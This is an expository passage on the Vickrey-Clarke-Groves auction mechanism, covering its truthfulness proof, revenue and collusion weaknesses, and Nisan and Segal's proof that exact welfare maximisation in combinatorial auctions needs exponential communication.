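# The VCG mechanism and the communication cost of exact welfare maximisation

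## Combinatorial auctions and how their communication is counted

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism is a way of selling several different items in one auction. It is named after the economists William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, who published the ideas behind it in 1961, 1971 and 1973. The auctioneer learns what the items are worth to each bidder, allocates them to maximise their total value to the winners, and charges each bidder the loss their presence causes the others. This payment makes honest bidding optimal. If bidders may value combinations of items in any way they like, the number of bits they must communicate to find the best allocation grows exponentially with the number of items, even when every bidder is honest.

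In a combinatorial auction, bidders can place values on combinations of items. Governments have used such auctions to sell radio spectrum licences. A licence for one region is often worth more to a telephone company that also holds the licence for a neighbouring region. According to *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015), dozens of these spectrum auctions have raised hundreds of billions of dollars. Economists have also proposed combinatorial auctions for airport landing slots, pollution permits and computing resources.

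### The auction model

There are m items and n bidders. A bundle is any set of the items, and each bidder has a valuation v, a private list of how much money v(S) every bundle S is worth to them. The theory assumes that the empty bundle is worth nothing, that adding items never reduces a bundle's value, and that bidders care only about the items they receive themselves.

An allocation gives each bidder a bundle, with no item going to two bidders. Its welfare is the sum of the bidders' values for the bundles they receive. A bidder who receives S and pays p has utility v(S) − p. Payments do not count towards welfare because they only move money from bidders to the seller.

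Lehmann, Lehmann and Nisan (2002), in *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities*, imagine a diner who would pay $10 for a fine steak, $10 for a fine bottle of wine, and $40 for the two together. Call this bidder Ann, and add a second bidder, Ben, to whom the items are worth the same whether he has one or both:

| Bundle | Value to Ann | Value to Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Steak | $10 | $20 |
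| Wine | $10 | $15 |
| Both | $40 | $35 |

There are four ways to allocate both items. Ann can take both (welfare 40), Ben can take both (35), Ann can take the wine and Ben the steak (30), or Ann can take the steak and Ben the wine (25). Giving Ann both maximises welfare. An auctioneer who sold the items one at a time would probably miss this allocation, because Ben values each single item more than Ann does. If Ann gets both and pays $35, her utility is $5.

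*The Communication Complexity of Combinatorial Auctions with Additional Succinct Bidders* (Qiu, Weinberg and Zhang, 2025) separates two difficulties that any such auction faces. First, the information is dispersed. Only Ann knows that she values the pair at $40, and only Ben knows his three numbers, so they must communicate before anyone can find the best allocation. Second, bidders may lie. If winners pay what they bid, Ann gains nothing by bidding $40 for the pair, whereas a bid of $36 would still win and leave her $4. If she misjudges Ben and bids $30, both items go to him and welfare drops from 40 to 35.

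Communication and lying are separate problems. Honest bidders still have to communicate their information, and bidders might still lie if communication were unlimited. The VCG mechanism deals with lying but requires a lot of communication, while the short protocols designed for honest bidders generally fail once bidders act strategically. Qiu and colleagues write that much less is known about handling both problems at once.

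### Five classes of valuation

Ann's items are complements: together they are worth more than the sum of their separate values. How hard the auction is depends largely on whether bidders may have valuations of this kind, and on what weaker traces of complementarity remain if they may not. Researchers therefore work with a chain of classes, each containing the one before:

gross substitutes ⊂ submodular ⊂ XOS ⊂ subadditive ⊂ general

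Lehmann and colleagues proved that the first four classes are all different, and the three-item examples below that separate them are theirs. At least three items are needed, because with two items all four classes require only that the pair be worth no more than the sum of the items' separate values.

A valuation has the gross substitutes property if raising the price of some items never makes the bidder drop an item whose price stayed the same. (If several bundles tie for best at the new prices, only one of them needs to contain the item.) Someone who would pay $10 for a blue shirt, $10 for a red one and only $10 for both has such a valuation. Raising the price of the blue shirt can only make the red one more attractive.

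A valuation is submodular if an item never adds more value to a larger bundle than to a smaller one contained in it. In symbols, v(S ∪ {x}) − v(S) ≥ v(T ∪ {x}) − v(T) whenever T contains S and x lies outside T. Suppose a bidder values three items at 2, 2 and 4, and values a bundle at the sum of its items' values, up to a cap of 4. This valuation is submodular, since each further item adds at most what remains below the cap, but it lacks the gross substitutes property. At prices 0, 1 and 2 the bidder buys items 1 and 2, for a utility of 4 − 1 = 3. If the price of item 1 rises from 0 to 2, the best purchase becomes item 3 alone, with utility 2. The bidder drops item 2 although its price has not changed, because item 2 was worth buying over item 3 only in combination with a cheap item 1.

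XOS valuations are named after the bidding language that describes them, "XOR of ORs of singletons". The bidder has several price lists, each with one number per item, and a bundle's value is the largest total its items have on any single list. Suppose any one item is worth 2, any two are also worth 2, and all three are worth 3. The lists (2, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0), (0, 0, 2) and (1, 1, 1) produce these values, so the valuation is XOS. It is not submodular, because the second item adds nothing and the third adds 1.

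A valuation is subadditive if two bundles together are never worth more than the sum of their separate values: v(S) + v(T) ≥ v(S ∪ T). Suppose any one item is worth 2, any two items 3, and all three 5. This valuation is subadditive, since 2 + 2 ≥ 3 and 2 + 3 ≥ 5, but it is not XOS. If it were, some list would give the three items a total of 5, and the two largest numbers on that list would add up to at least 10/3, which is more than the 3 that two items are worth. The example also shows that a subadditive valuation can have complements. To a bidder who already owns one item, either of the others adds 1, but the two together add 3.

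General valuations need only satisfy the basic assumptions, under which extra items never reduce value. Ann's valuation is general but not subadditive, since 10 + 10 < 40.

Gross substitutes is the smallest of these classes. Lehmann and colleagues show that for three or more items its valuations have zero volume in the space with one coordinate for each non-empty bundle, while the submodular valuations have positive volume. Dobzinski (2016), in *Computational Efficiency Requires Simple Taxation*, points out that the number of gross substitutes valuations still grows doubly exponentially with m, so identifying one takes exponentially many bits. Restricting bidders to a smaller class therefore does not in itself make their valuations short enough to state in full. If it helps, it does so because the structure of the class lets an auctioneer find a good allocation without learning the full valuations.

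### Why nobody can simply report everything

With m items there are 2^m − 1 non-empty bundles, and a complete valuation needs a number for each. The last column gives the time it would take to type one digit per bundle at 200 keystrokes a minute, the speed of an average typist according to Nisan and Segal (2006), *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*.

| Items (m) | m³ | Bundles (2^m − 1) | Time to type one digit per bundle |
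|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,023 | 5 minutes |
| 20 | 8,000 | 1,048,575 | 87 hours |
| 30 | 27,000 | 1,073,741,823 | 10 years |
| 40 | 64,000 | 1,099,511,627,775 | over 10,000 years |

The second column grows polynomially, as a fixed power of m. The third grows exponentially, roughly doubling with each added item. The two are about equal at ten items, but at forty the third is 17 million times larger. Nisan and Segal wrote in 2006 that a billion numbers were beyond any human or machine. A phone can now store that many, but the bidder would still have to work out what each of a billion bundles is worth.

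The question is whether bidders can find the best allocation with polynomial communication, meaning a number of bits bounded by a fixed power of m and n. This is demanding because, as *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) notes, the bound is only logarithmic in the size of what each bidder knows.

### Protocols, bits and approximation

A protocol is a set of rules that determine who sends which message when, and which allocation results. It can be drawn as a tree in which each node specifies which bidders speak, their messages determine which branch to follow, and each leaf gives a final allocation. Everyone sees every message, as if all were writing on one blackboard.

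In a small example, two bidders, Ann and Ben, compete for one item, and each values it at a whole number from 0 to 3. If both report their values simultaneously, each sends 2 bits, for a total of 4. Three bits suffice if Ann announces her value first and Ben then replies with one bit saying whether his is higher. The tree for this protocol has a root where Ann speaks, four nodes below it where Ben speaks (one for each value Ann can announce), and two leaves under each of these, giving the item to Ann or to Ben. Speaking in turn saves bits because the later speaker can omit information that no longer matters. In a large auction, as Nisan and Segal observe, a bidder need not report a value for an allocation that earlier messages have ruled out.

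The communication of a protocol is the largest number of bits the bidders send, over all valuations they might have. A protocol that usually ends after ten bits but needs a million for one combination of valuations counts as a million-bit protocol. The communication cost of a task is the lowest communication of any protocol that performs it, so proving that a task needs a lot of communication means showing that every possible protocol for it uses many bits.

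This measure doesn't count computation, so bidders and the auctioneer may compute for as long as they like. But computation can be hard even where communication is easy. A single-minded bidder, who wants only one particular bundle, can name the bundle and its value in a short message. Qiu and colleagues call valuations that bidders can state with polynomial communication "succinct". If every bidder's valuation is succinct, they can all report in full, and the dispersal of information is no longer an obstacle. Finding the best allocation from these reports is still NP-hard, which means that researchers know of no method that is fast on every input and doubt that one exists. Nisan and Segal nevertheless judge communication to be the tighter bottleneck in practice, since software of their time could already find optimal allocations for hundreds of items and thousands of bids.

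Counting bits makes sense only if the values have limited precision. Nisan and Segal show that if values can be any real numbers between 0 and 1, no finite protocol can guarantee any positive share of the maximum welfare, even in the sale of one item to two bidders. The values may be 1/10, 1/100, or any smaller power of ten. When one bidder's value is ten times the other's, picking the wrong bidder loses nine tenths of the welfare. This can happen at infinitely many scales, and no fixed number of bits can prevent it at all of them. The same argument with powers of a hundred or a thousand gives losses of 99% or 99.9%, and larger powers bring the loss as close to 100% as we like.

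Authors therefore assume that every value comes from a finite range. Dobzinski gives each number a fixed count of bits, k, and includes k in the communication cost. Qiu (2026), in *The Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design, Revisited*, allows an enormous range of magnitudes but chooses the permitted values so that each can be written in a number of bits proportional to m. The restriction has little effect on welfare. If n bidders round their values to the nearest multiple of ε, the total value of any allocation changes by at most nε/2, so the allocation that is best after rounding is within nε of the optimum. For example, ten bidders who round to the cent lose at most ten cents in total.

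Because exact maximisation may require too much communication, much of the research studies approximation. A protocol gives a c-approximation if its allocation has at least 1/c of the maximum welfare on every input, so a 1-approximation is exact and a 2-approximation guarantees at least half the maximum.

### Value queries and demand queries

Many protocols let bidders communicate only by answering standard questions. In a value query, a bidder is given a bundle and replies with how much she values it. For example, Ann answers 40 when asked about the steak and the wine together.

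A demand query gives a bidder a price for each item, and the bidder replies with a bundle that maximises their utility at those prices. At $16 per item, Ann would buy the pair (40 − 32 = 8) and Ben only the steak (20 − 16 = 4).

Demand queries are more powerful than value queries, because a few of them can replace a value query. Blumrosen and Nisan found the method. To learn what the pair is worth to Ann, the auctioneer first offers the steak for free and the wine at a price t. Ann takes the wine if t is below the $30 that it adds to the steak, and refuses it if t is above. The auctioneer finds the $30 by halving the range of possible prices with each question. The auctioneer then prices the wine too high for Ann to buy and searches the same way for the value of the steak alone, which is $10. The pair is therefore worth $40. If Ann's values are whole dollars no higher than 63, each search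 takes six questions, for a total of twelve.

For a larger bundle, the auctioneer adds the items one by one in the same way, pricing everything outside the bundle too high to buy. *Santa Claus and Weighted Nash Social Welfare with Subadditive Valuations* (2026) works out the precision needed, and the number of demand queries grows in proportion to the size of the bundle times the number of bits allowed for encoding values. *Optimization with Demand Oracles* (2011) notes that, in the other direction, simulating one demand query may take exponentially many value queries.

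Each answer is either a short number or a bundle, which takes only m bits to name. A protocol that makes polynomially many queries therefore uses polynomial communication. So if a task needs exponentially many bits, no protocol can solve it with polynomially many queries of either kind.

### Two meanings of truthfulness

So far the bidders have followed the protocol as instructed. To give them a reason to do so, the auctioneer attaches payments as well as allocations to the leaves of the tree, which turns the protocol into a mechanism. The mechanism includes a prescribed strategy for each bidder, which specifies the message an honest bidder with a given valuation should send at each node.

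A mechanism is truthful if each bidder does best by following the protocol honestly whenever each of the others follows it for some valuation. Economists call this an ex-post equilibrium, because no bidder regrets having been honest even after learning the others' valuations.

A mechanism is dominant-strategy truthful if following the protocol honestly is best for each bidder whatever the others do, even if the others send messages that no valuation would explain. Every such mechanism is also truthful, but the converse can fail when bidders speak in turn, because a later bidder can make their answers depend on what an earlier one said. Dobzinski, Ron and Vondrak (2022), in *On the Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design*, admit that some papers in the field should have been more explicit about this distinction.

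## How VCG payments make truthful bidding optimal

### Vickrey's second-price auction

The simplest truthful mechanism sells one item. Suppose first that bidders submit sealed bids and the highest bidder wins and pays that bid. Everyone then bids below their value, by an amount that depends on what they expect of their rivals. In *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, Vickrey worked out the equilibrium for N bidders whose values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Each bids (N − 1)/N of their value, which is half of it with two bidders and nine tenths with ten. The item still goes to whoever values it most here, but it may go to someone else if the bidders' values are distributed differently from one another or if bidders misjudge their rivals.

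Vickrey's 1961 paper proposed that the highest bidder should win but pay only the second-highest bid. Take a bidder who values the item at $10, and let r be the highest bid from anyone else, in dollars. If r is below 10, an honest bid of $10 wins and gains 10 − r. Any other bid either wins at the same price or loses and gains nothing. If r is above 10, an honest bid loses and gains nothing, while a bid high enough to win would mean paying more than the item is worth to the bidder. So no bid does better than $10, whatever r is. Bidders therefore need to know only what the item is worth to them, not what the rest of the market will do, which Vickrey counted among the method's main advantages.

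The price must be the second-highest bid. Vickrey noted that if the winner paid the third-highest, bidders would do best to bid somewhat above their values, by an amount that would again depend on their rivals. He also saw that the seller might submit a false bid just below the top one, and suggested that a trustworthy third party hold the bids. His argument for honest bidding assumes that bidders do not collude.

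Vickrey extended the rule to several identical items. A bidder who wins K of them pays the sum of the K highest losing bids made by others. Ausubel and Milgrom's *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* gives an example in which a bidder wins two units and the competitors' highest losing bids are 12 and 11. The bidder pays 23, the value of the two units to the bidders who would otherwise have won them. This version assumes that no bidder values a further unit more than the previous one. When the items differ and may be complements, the auctioneer can't add up losing bids for single units and has to calculate the loss to the other bidders directly.

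### Clarke, Groves and the free term

Edward Clarke reached the same principle in 1971 while studying public goods, which a community provides for all its members or for none. Under the rule that *Incentive-based Decentralization* describes, anyone whose report changes a yes-or-no decision pays the net value that the others placed on the opposite decision. Suppose three neighbours must decide whether to build a footbridge, which they value at +30, −10 and −15 after paying their shares of the cost. The total is +5, so they build it. Without the first neighbour the total would be −25 and they would not build it, so the first neighbour pays 25 and keeps a gain of 5. The other two don't change the decision, so they pay nothing beyond their shares.

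In *Incentives in Teams*, Groves (1973) considered a firm whose head allocates resources among its subunits. Each manager knows things about their own subunit that the head does not, and may misreport them to get a better allocation. Groves let each subunit keep its own profit and had the head pay it the expected profits of all the other subunits, minus a fixed charge that Groves compared to a franchise price. A manager's total is then the expected profit of the whole firm minus a constant, so managers who want the most for themselves also want what is best for the firm and have no reason to mislead the head.

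In an auction, the items are the resources and the bidders' values are the profits. Let r_j be the valuation that bidder j reports, true or not, and let X be the allocation that maximises total reported value, with X_j the bundle for bidder j. The Groves payment of bidder i is

p_i = h_i − Σ_{j≠i} r_j(X_j)

The sum is the other bidders' reported value for their own bundles. The free term h_i must not depend on bidder i's report. Groves used a constant, but Csóka (2026) notes in *From the Social Choice Problem to a Collusion-Proof Tendering Mechanism* that any function of the others' reports will do. With h_i = 0, the auctioneer would pay every bidder the whole value that the others receive, which would be far too expensive.

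Clarke's rule corresponds to one particular choice of the free term: the largest welfare W_{−i} that the other bidders could have had if bidder i had stayed away. The payment becomes

p_i = W_{−i} − Σ_{j≠i} r_j(X_j)

This is the VCG payment. Its first term is the value the others could have had without bidder i, and its second is the value they get with bidder i present, so the difference is the loss that bidder i causes them. With a single item, the others get nothing when the winner takes part, but the second-highest bidder would have had the item otherwise, so the winner pays the second-highest bid, as in Vickrey's rule.

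### The proof of truthfulness

Fix any reports by the other bidders. Let X be the allocation that results if bidder i reports the true valuation v_i, and Y the allocation that results from some other report. Under the other report, bidder i's utility is:

1. v_i(Y_i) − p_i
2. = v_i(Y_i) + Σ_{j≠i} r_j(Y_j) − h_i
3. ≤ v_i(X_i) + Σ_{j≠i} r_j(X_j) − h_i
4. = the utility from reporting v_i

Line 2 substitutes the Groves payment. Its first two terms add up to the welfare of allocation Y, calculated from bidder i's true value and the others' reported values. If bidder i is honest, the auctioneer maximises this same welfare measure. The auctioneer could have chosen Y, so X has at least as much welfare, which gives line 3. The free term is unchanged in line 4 because it doesn't depend on bidder i's report.

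Line 3 depends on exact maximisation. If the auctioneer chose an allocation that was only close to the best, Y could be better than X, and bidder i could gain by lying. The proof assumes nothing about the others' reports except that they stay fixed while bidder i decides. VCG is therefore dominant-strategy truthful if everyone reports at the same time, but only the weaker form of truthfulness is certain if bidders report in turn.

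Clarke's choice of free term, W_{−i}, also guarantees that honest bidders never lose money and that no bidder is ever paid. Putting W_{−i} into line 4 gives an honest bidder a utility of W − W_{−i}, where W is the maximum welfare with everyone present, so the bidder gains exactly what their presence adds to total welfare. This cannot be negative, because the auctioneer could always give bidder i nothing and allocate the items as if bidder i were absent. The payment p_i cannot be negative either. If bidder i left, the others could keep the bundles they have, so W_{−i} is at least as large as the value of those bundles.

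### An example with three bidders

Two items, A and B, are for sale. Bidder 1 wants only the pair and values it at 10. Bidder 2 wants only A and values it at 6, and bidder 3 wants only B and values it at 7. All three report their values truthfully.

| Bidders present | Best allocation | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| All three | A to bidder 2, B to bidder 3 | 13 |
| Without bidder 1 | A to bidder 2, B to bidder 3 | 13 |
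| Without bidder 2 | Both to bidder 1 | 10 |
| Without bidder 3 | Both to bidder 1 | 10 |

Bidders 2 and 3 win. Without bidder 2, the others' welfare would be 10. With bidder 2, it is bidder 3's 7, so bidder 2 pays 10 − 7 = 3. Similarly, bidder 3 pays 10 − 6 = 4, and bidder 1 pays 13 − 13 = 0. The seller collects 7, and each winner's utility is 3, the amount that winner adds to welfare (13 − 10). With h_i = 0, the seller would have paid 13 to bidder 1, 7 to bidder 2 and 6 to bidder 3.

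There are infinitely many lies bidder 2 could tell to try to do better, but each gets bidder 2 one of four bundles, and the other bidders' reports determine the payment for each bundle.

| Bundle bidder 2 receives | Most the others can get from what is left | Payment | True value to bidder 2 | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 7 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 0 | −10 |
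| A and B | 0 | 10 | 6 | −4 |

Truthful bidding gives bidder 2 its best outcome. Reporting 4 or 600 for A would also win A at a price of 3. If bidder 2 reported less than 3 for A, bidder 1 would win both items.

If bidders 2 and 3 instead value their items at 10 each, they still win. Without bidder 2, the others could get a total value of 10, from either bidder 1 or bidder 3. With bidder 2 present, they still get 10, all of it from bidder 3, so bidder 2 pays nothing. By the same reasoning, bidder 3 pays nothing. The seller's revenue falls from 7 to 0 even though the winners are willing to pay more than before.

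Revenue falls gradually as the winners bid more. If bidder 2 values A at a and bidder 3 values B at b, with neither value above 10 and a + b at least 10, then bidder 2 pays 10 − b and bidder 3 pays 10 − a, so revenue is 20 − a − b. Each extra dollar that one winner bids lowers the other's payment by a dollar, because the other has less to add to outbid the 10. *Revenue Non-monotonicity in Matching Markets* (Hartline, 2026) describes VCG as infamous for this behaviour in combinatorial auctions.

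### Why other payments cannot replace them

Two theorems show that if the set of possible valuations is rich enough, a seller who dislikes this outcome cannot find different payments that keep honest bidding optimal and still put the items where they are worth most. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in the 1970s that if bidders may have any valuations, every dominant-strategy truthful mechanism that always maximises welfare must use Groves payments. Holmström (1979), in *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains*, extended the result to smaller sets of valuations, provided each bidder's set is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of any two valuations in it.

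Ausubel and Milgrom prove a version with a weaker condition on the set of possible valuations. The set must contain the zero valuation, which assigns zero to every bundle, and a smooth path within the set must connect any two of its valuations. Under this condition, VCG is the only dominant-strategy truthful mechanism that always maximises welfare and neither charges nor pays losing bidders.

The proof scales a valuation up from zero. A bidder has the valuation t·v, where t rises from 0 to 1, and the others' reports stay fixed. A small increase in t raises the value of the bidder's current bundle S at the rate v(S). It also changes the bidder's report, but honest reports are already optimal, so a slight change in the report has no first-order effect on utility. The bidder's utility at t = 1 is therefore the utility at t = 0 plus the integral of this rate from t = 0 to t = 1. The integral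 depends only on the allocations, and all mechanisms that maximise welfare choose the same allocations, apart from ties. Two such mechanisms can thus differ only in the utility they give at t = 0, which is the free term and does not depend on what the bidder reports.

In the first version of the example, scaling bidder 2's valuation by t gives a value of 6t for A. Bidder 2 wins when 6t + 7 > 10, so when t > 1/2. Their utility grows with t at a rate of 0 up to that point and 6 after it. If bidder 2 pays nothing when A is worth nothing to them, their utility at t = 1 is 6 × 1/2 = 3, so the price of A must be 6 − 3 = 3.

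All five classes of valuation, from gross substitutes to general, meet Ausubel and Milgrom's condition, because multiplying all of a valuation's values by the same factor keeps it in its class. The theorems need values that vary continuously, whereas counting bits requires values from a finite range. With a finite range, payments can differ slightly from VCG payments while truthful bidding stays optimal. For example, if one item is for sale, all values are whole dollars, and a rival who wins ties has bid $8, truthful bidding is optimal at any price between $8 and $9.

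Maniyar (2026) shows in *Fair Combinatorial Auctions* that two natural requirements also determine the free term h_i. If honest bidders must never lose and the seller must never pay them, a bidder who reports zero for everything has to pay exactly zero. The items then go to the others in the best way, so their total is W_{−i}, and a payment of zero requires h_i = W_{−i}. Since h_i does not depend on the bidder's report, it has this value for every other report too. VCG is therefore the only truthful, welfare-maximising mechanism that meets both requirements. *Inference Auctions* (2026) notes that VCG also brings in the most revenue of all truthful mechanisms that maximise welfare and never make an honest bidder lose.

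An auctioneer who wants honest bidders and the best allocation every time must charge Groves payments, and these induce honesty only because the allocation is exactly optimal. Changing the payment rule therefore cannot avoid the communication that exact maximisation requires.

### Low revenue and collusion

A real auction has produced zero payments like those in the example. In March 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) completed its broadcast incentive auction, which moved spectrum from television stations to mobile carriers. According to *Market Design and the FCC Incentive Auction* (Ausubel, Aperjis and Baranov, 2017), it was the first auction to build the voluntary clearing of spectrum into the allocation. An initial stage settled how many frequency blocks each bidder won in each area. A second stage assigned the specific blocks and used VCG to price them.

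Lawrence Ausubel and Oleg Baranov analysed the second stage in a 2026 article in the *Journal of Economic Theory*, and Maniyar reports their figures for the area around DeKalb, Illinois, and Kenosha, Wisconsin. T-Mobile bid $3.5 million for the three blocks it received and U.S. Cellular bid $8.7 million for its three, a total of $12.2 million, but both paid nothing. Dish Network had bid about $237,000 for one of the blocks that went to U.S. Cellular, and received a different block instead. A VCG payment of zero means that the other bidders could have done no better if that winner had bid nothing. This was true of T-Mobile and U.S. Cellular separately, as it was of bidders 2 and 3. Ausubel and Baranov found three areas with no revenue in this auction.

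Economists call an outcome stable, or in the core, if no group consisting of the seller and some of the bidders could do better by trading among themselves. The outcome in the second version of the three-bidder example is not stable, because bidder 1 could offer the seller 5 for both items and both would gain. Ausubel and Milgrom give the same example with two spectrum licences and values of $2 billion. They note that if the seller had offered the licences only as a package, three bidders would have been willing to pay $2 billion for it. They think this shortfall in revenue rules out VCG for most practical purposes.

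Complements cause these problems. Suppose bidder 1 values each item at 5 and the pair at 10, while the other two still value theirs at 10. Without bidder 2, bidder 1 would take A and the others would have a total value of 15 instead of 10, so bidder 2 now pays 5. Bidder 3 also pays 5, so the seller collects 10. Ausubel and Milgrom prove that if all bidders have gross substitutes valuations, the VCG outcome is always stable. If even one bidder's valuation lacks this property, the problems return for some additive valuations of the other bidders, meaning valuations in which a bundle is worth the sum of its items.

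A stable outcome can still bring the seller little revenue. Maniyar considers three identical licences and two buyers who each want one and value it at 10 and 8. There are enough licences for both, so VCG charges nothing, and the outcome is stable. In the FCC case, too, payments of about $237,000 would have been enough to rule out a separate deal with Dish, compared with bids of $12.2 million.

Collusion is a second weakness, and when items are complements, even losing bidders can profit from it. Suppose bidder 1 still wants the pair at 10, but A is worth only 3 to bidder 2, and B only 4 to bidder 3. If everyone bids honestly, bidder 1 wins both items. If bidders 2 and 3 agree to bid 10 each, they win one item each and pay nothing. Neither could profit this way alone. If bidder 2 bid 10 while bidder 3 honestly bid 4, bidder 2 would win A but pay 10 − 4 = 6 for an item worth 3. The truthfulness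 proof covers only one bidder deviating at a time, so it doesn't rule out such agreements. Ausubel and Milgrom add that a single losing bidder who wants both items can do the same by registering under two names.

Even without an agreement, bidders may settle into an equilibrium that wastes value. Csóka describes a second-price auction in which the item is worth 0 or 2 to the first bidder and 1 or 3 to the second. If the first always bids 0 and the second always bids 3, neither has a reason to change, because the first could win only by paying 3 and the second already gets the item for nothing. But when the values are 2 and 1, the second bidder gets the item even though the first values it more. Truthful bidding is also optimal for each of them, but it isn't their only optimal strategy.

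Limited budgets undermine honest bidding more directly, because the theory assumes bidders can pay up to their full value. In an example from Ausubel and Milgrom, a bidder values each of two licences at $1 billion but can spend only $1.2 billion, and a rival bids $800 million for a single licence. If a third bidder stays out, the first does best to win both licences, which requires a bid below $400 million for a single one. If the third bidder offers $1.1 billion for a licence, the first does best to win just one, which requires a bid above $800 million for it, so no single bid is best in both cases.

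Some auctioneers and researchers respond by giving up truthfulness. *Weakest Bidder Types and New Core-Selecting Combinatorial Auctions* (2025) describes auctions that raise prices until the outcome is stable with respect to the bids. Bidders can then gain by misreporting, so most designs choose the stable prices that minimise that incentive. These auctions still begin by looking for the allocation with the highest total of bids, which is the same problem VCG has to solve.

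### What the auctioneer must compute

VCG needs the exact optimum with all bidders present, which gives the allocation and the total W. To price bidder i, the auctioneer also needs W_{−i}, the exact optimum without that bidder. *Inference Auctions*, which applies VCG to an AI provider's scheduling of users' requests, describes the straightforward method of setting one user's bids to zero, rerunning the optimisation, and repeating this for every user. With n bidders, that makes n + 1 optimisations. The three-bidder example took four, with results of 13, 13, 10 and 10.

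Only the winners need a separate optimisation. A bidder who receives nothing pays nothing, since the others already have the best allocation they could have had alone. At most m bidders can win when there are m items, so an auction with a thousand bidders and ten items needs at most eleven optimisations, one to find the allocation and one for each winner. These must be exact, because an error in W_{−i} that depended on bidder i's report would make the free term depend on it too, and the proof of truthfulness would fail.

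The payments therefore add little to the communication. If a protocol can find an exact optimum with C bits, the bidders can run it n + 1 times, once with everyone and once without each bidder, for a total of (n + 1)C bits. If C were polynomial in m and n, the total communication would be too, but for general valuations C is exponential in the number of items.

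## Why finding the best allocation takes exponentially many bits

Nisan and Segal proved that when valuations are general, any auction that always finds the best allocation must sometimes use exponentially many bits of communication. This includes auctions with several rounds, where bidders start with a few bundles and then state values only for those that earlier rounds have shown to matter. Before the early 2000s, auction designers had some hope that such auctions could avoid exponential communication. The bound holds even for two bidders who follow their instructions honestly, and it extends to larger auctions because any further bidders might value every bundle at zero.

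The proof works by counting transcripts. A transcript is the full sequence of messages the bidders send in one run of a protocol. A protocol that never uses more than C bits has at most 2^C transcripts. If more than 2^C inputs must all have different transcripts, C bits are too few.

### The crossing property

If bidders 1 and 2 produce the same transcript with valuations (v, w) as with (v′, w′), they also produce it with the mixed pairs (v, w′) and (v′, w).

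Weinberg (2017), in *Communication Complexity*, proves this by showing that neither bidder can be the first to depart from the shared transcript. In the mixed pair v with w′, each bidder chooses messages using only their own valuation and the messages so far. While those messages match the shared transcript, bidder 1 sends the same next message as in the pair v with w, and bidder 2 sends the same next message as in the pair v′ with w′. Both pairs produce the shared transcript, so the mixed pair does too, and the same argument applies to v′ with w. Since the transcript determines the allocation, all four pairs end with the same allocation.

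The auction of one item to two bidders with whole-number values from 0 to 3 shows how this limits a protocol. Three bits were enough when one bidder announced a value and the other replied. Segal's *Communication in Economic Mechanisms* (2006) gives a protocol that needs only two. Bidder 1 says "low" for a value of 0 or 1 and "high" for 2 or 3, and bidder 2 then names the winner. After "low", bidder 2 names bidder 1 only if bidder 2's own value is 0. After "high", bidder 2 names bidder 1 unless bidder 2's own value is 3. The table lists the transcript for every pair of values.

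| Bidder 1's value | Bidder 2 has 0 | Bidder 2 has 1 | Bidder 2 has 2 | Bidder 2 has 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | low, 1 wins | low, 2 wins | low, 2 wins | low, 2 wins |
| 1 | low, 1 wins | low, 2 wins | low, 2 wins | low, 2 wins |
| 2 | high, 1 wins | high, 1 wins | high, 1 wins | high, 2 wins |
| 3 | high, 1 wins | high, 1 wins | high, 1 wins | high, 2 wins |

No protocol can find the best allocation with one bit. There are four cases in which both bidders have the same value. If (1, 1) and (2, 2) shared a transcript, then (1, 2) and (2, 1) would share it too, and the same bidder would win in both. But bidder 2 should win in (1, 2) and bidder 1 in (2, 1). The same conflict arises for any two of the four cases, so they need four different transcripts, which take at least two bits. These cases lie on the diagonal of the table, where each of the four transcripts appears once.

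Such a collection of inputs is a fooling set. Any two of its members must produce different transcripts, so if the set has F members, every protocol must use at least log₂ F bits. Proving an exponential lower bound for m items this way therefore requires a fooling set whose size is doubly exponential in m.

### Dual valuations

In all four cases on the diagonal, welfare is the same whoever wins. Nisan and Segal looked for pairs of valuations with the same property for many items, so that every allocation of the items is equally good. The argument below is the direct one from their early draft, *The Communication Complexity of Efficient Allocation Problems* (2002). The published version reaches the same bound using prices that support the allocation.

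Let M be the set of all items. The dual of a valuation v is the valuation

dual(S) = v(M) − v(M without S)

If bidder 1 has valuation v and owns everything, dual(S) is the value they would lose by giving up S, and therefore the VCG payment that bidder 2 would owe for S. The dual meets the basic assumptions on valuations. The empty bundle is worth v(M) − v(M) = 0, and adding items to S never lowers its dual value because it leaves bidder 1 with less.

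Now let bidder 2's valuation be the dual of bidder 1's valuation v. If bidder 2 receives S and bidder 1 keeps the rest, welfare is v(M without S) + v(M) − v(M without S), which equals v(M) for every S. We call two such valuations a matched pair.

Here are two valuations for the items A and B, with their duals:

| Bundle | v | Dual of v | v′ | Dual of v′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
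| B | 4 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Both | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The dual of v gives A a value of 10 − 4 = 6, because a bidder who gives up A is left with B, which is worth 4. The next table shows the total welfare of each allocation for the two matched pairs and the two mixed pairs.

| Bidder 1 gets | Bidder 2 gets | v with dual of v | v′ with dual of v′ | v with dual of v′ | v′ with dual of v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
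| Both | Nothing | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A | B | 3 + 7 = 10 | 5 + 5 = 10 | 3 + 5 = 8 | 5 + 7 = 12 |
| B | A | 4 + 6 = 10 | 4 + 6 = 10 | 4 + 6 = 10 | 4 + 6 = 10 |
| Nothing | Both | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

In the last column, the only optimal allocation gives A to bidder 1 and B to bidder 2. In the column before it, every allocation except this one is optimal. If the two matched pairs had the same transcript, the mixed pairs would have it too, and the protocol would choose the same allocation for both mixed pairs. That allocation would be suboptimal for at least one of them, so the matched pairs need different transcripts.

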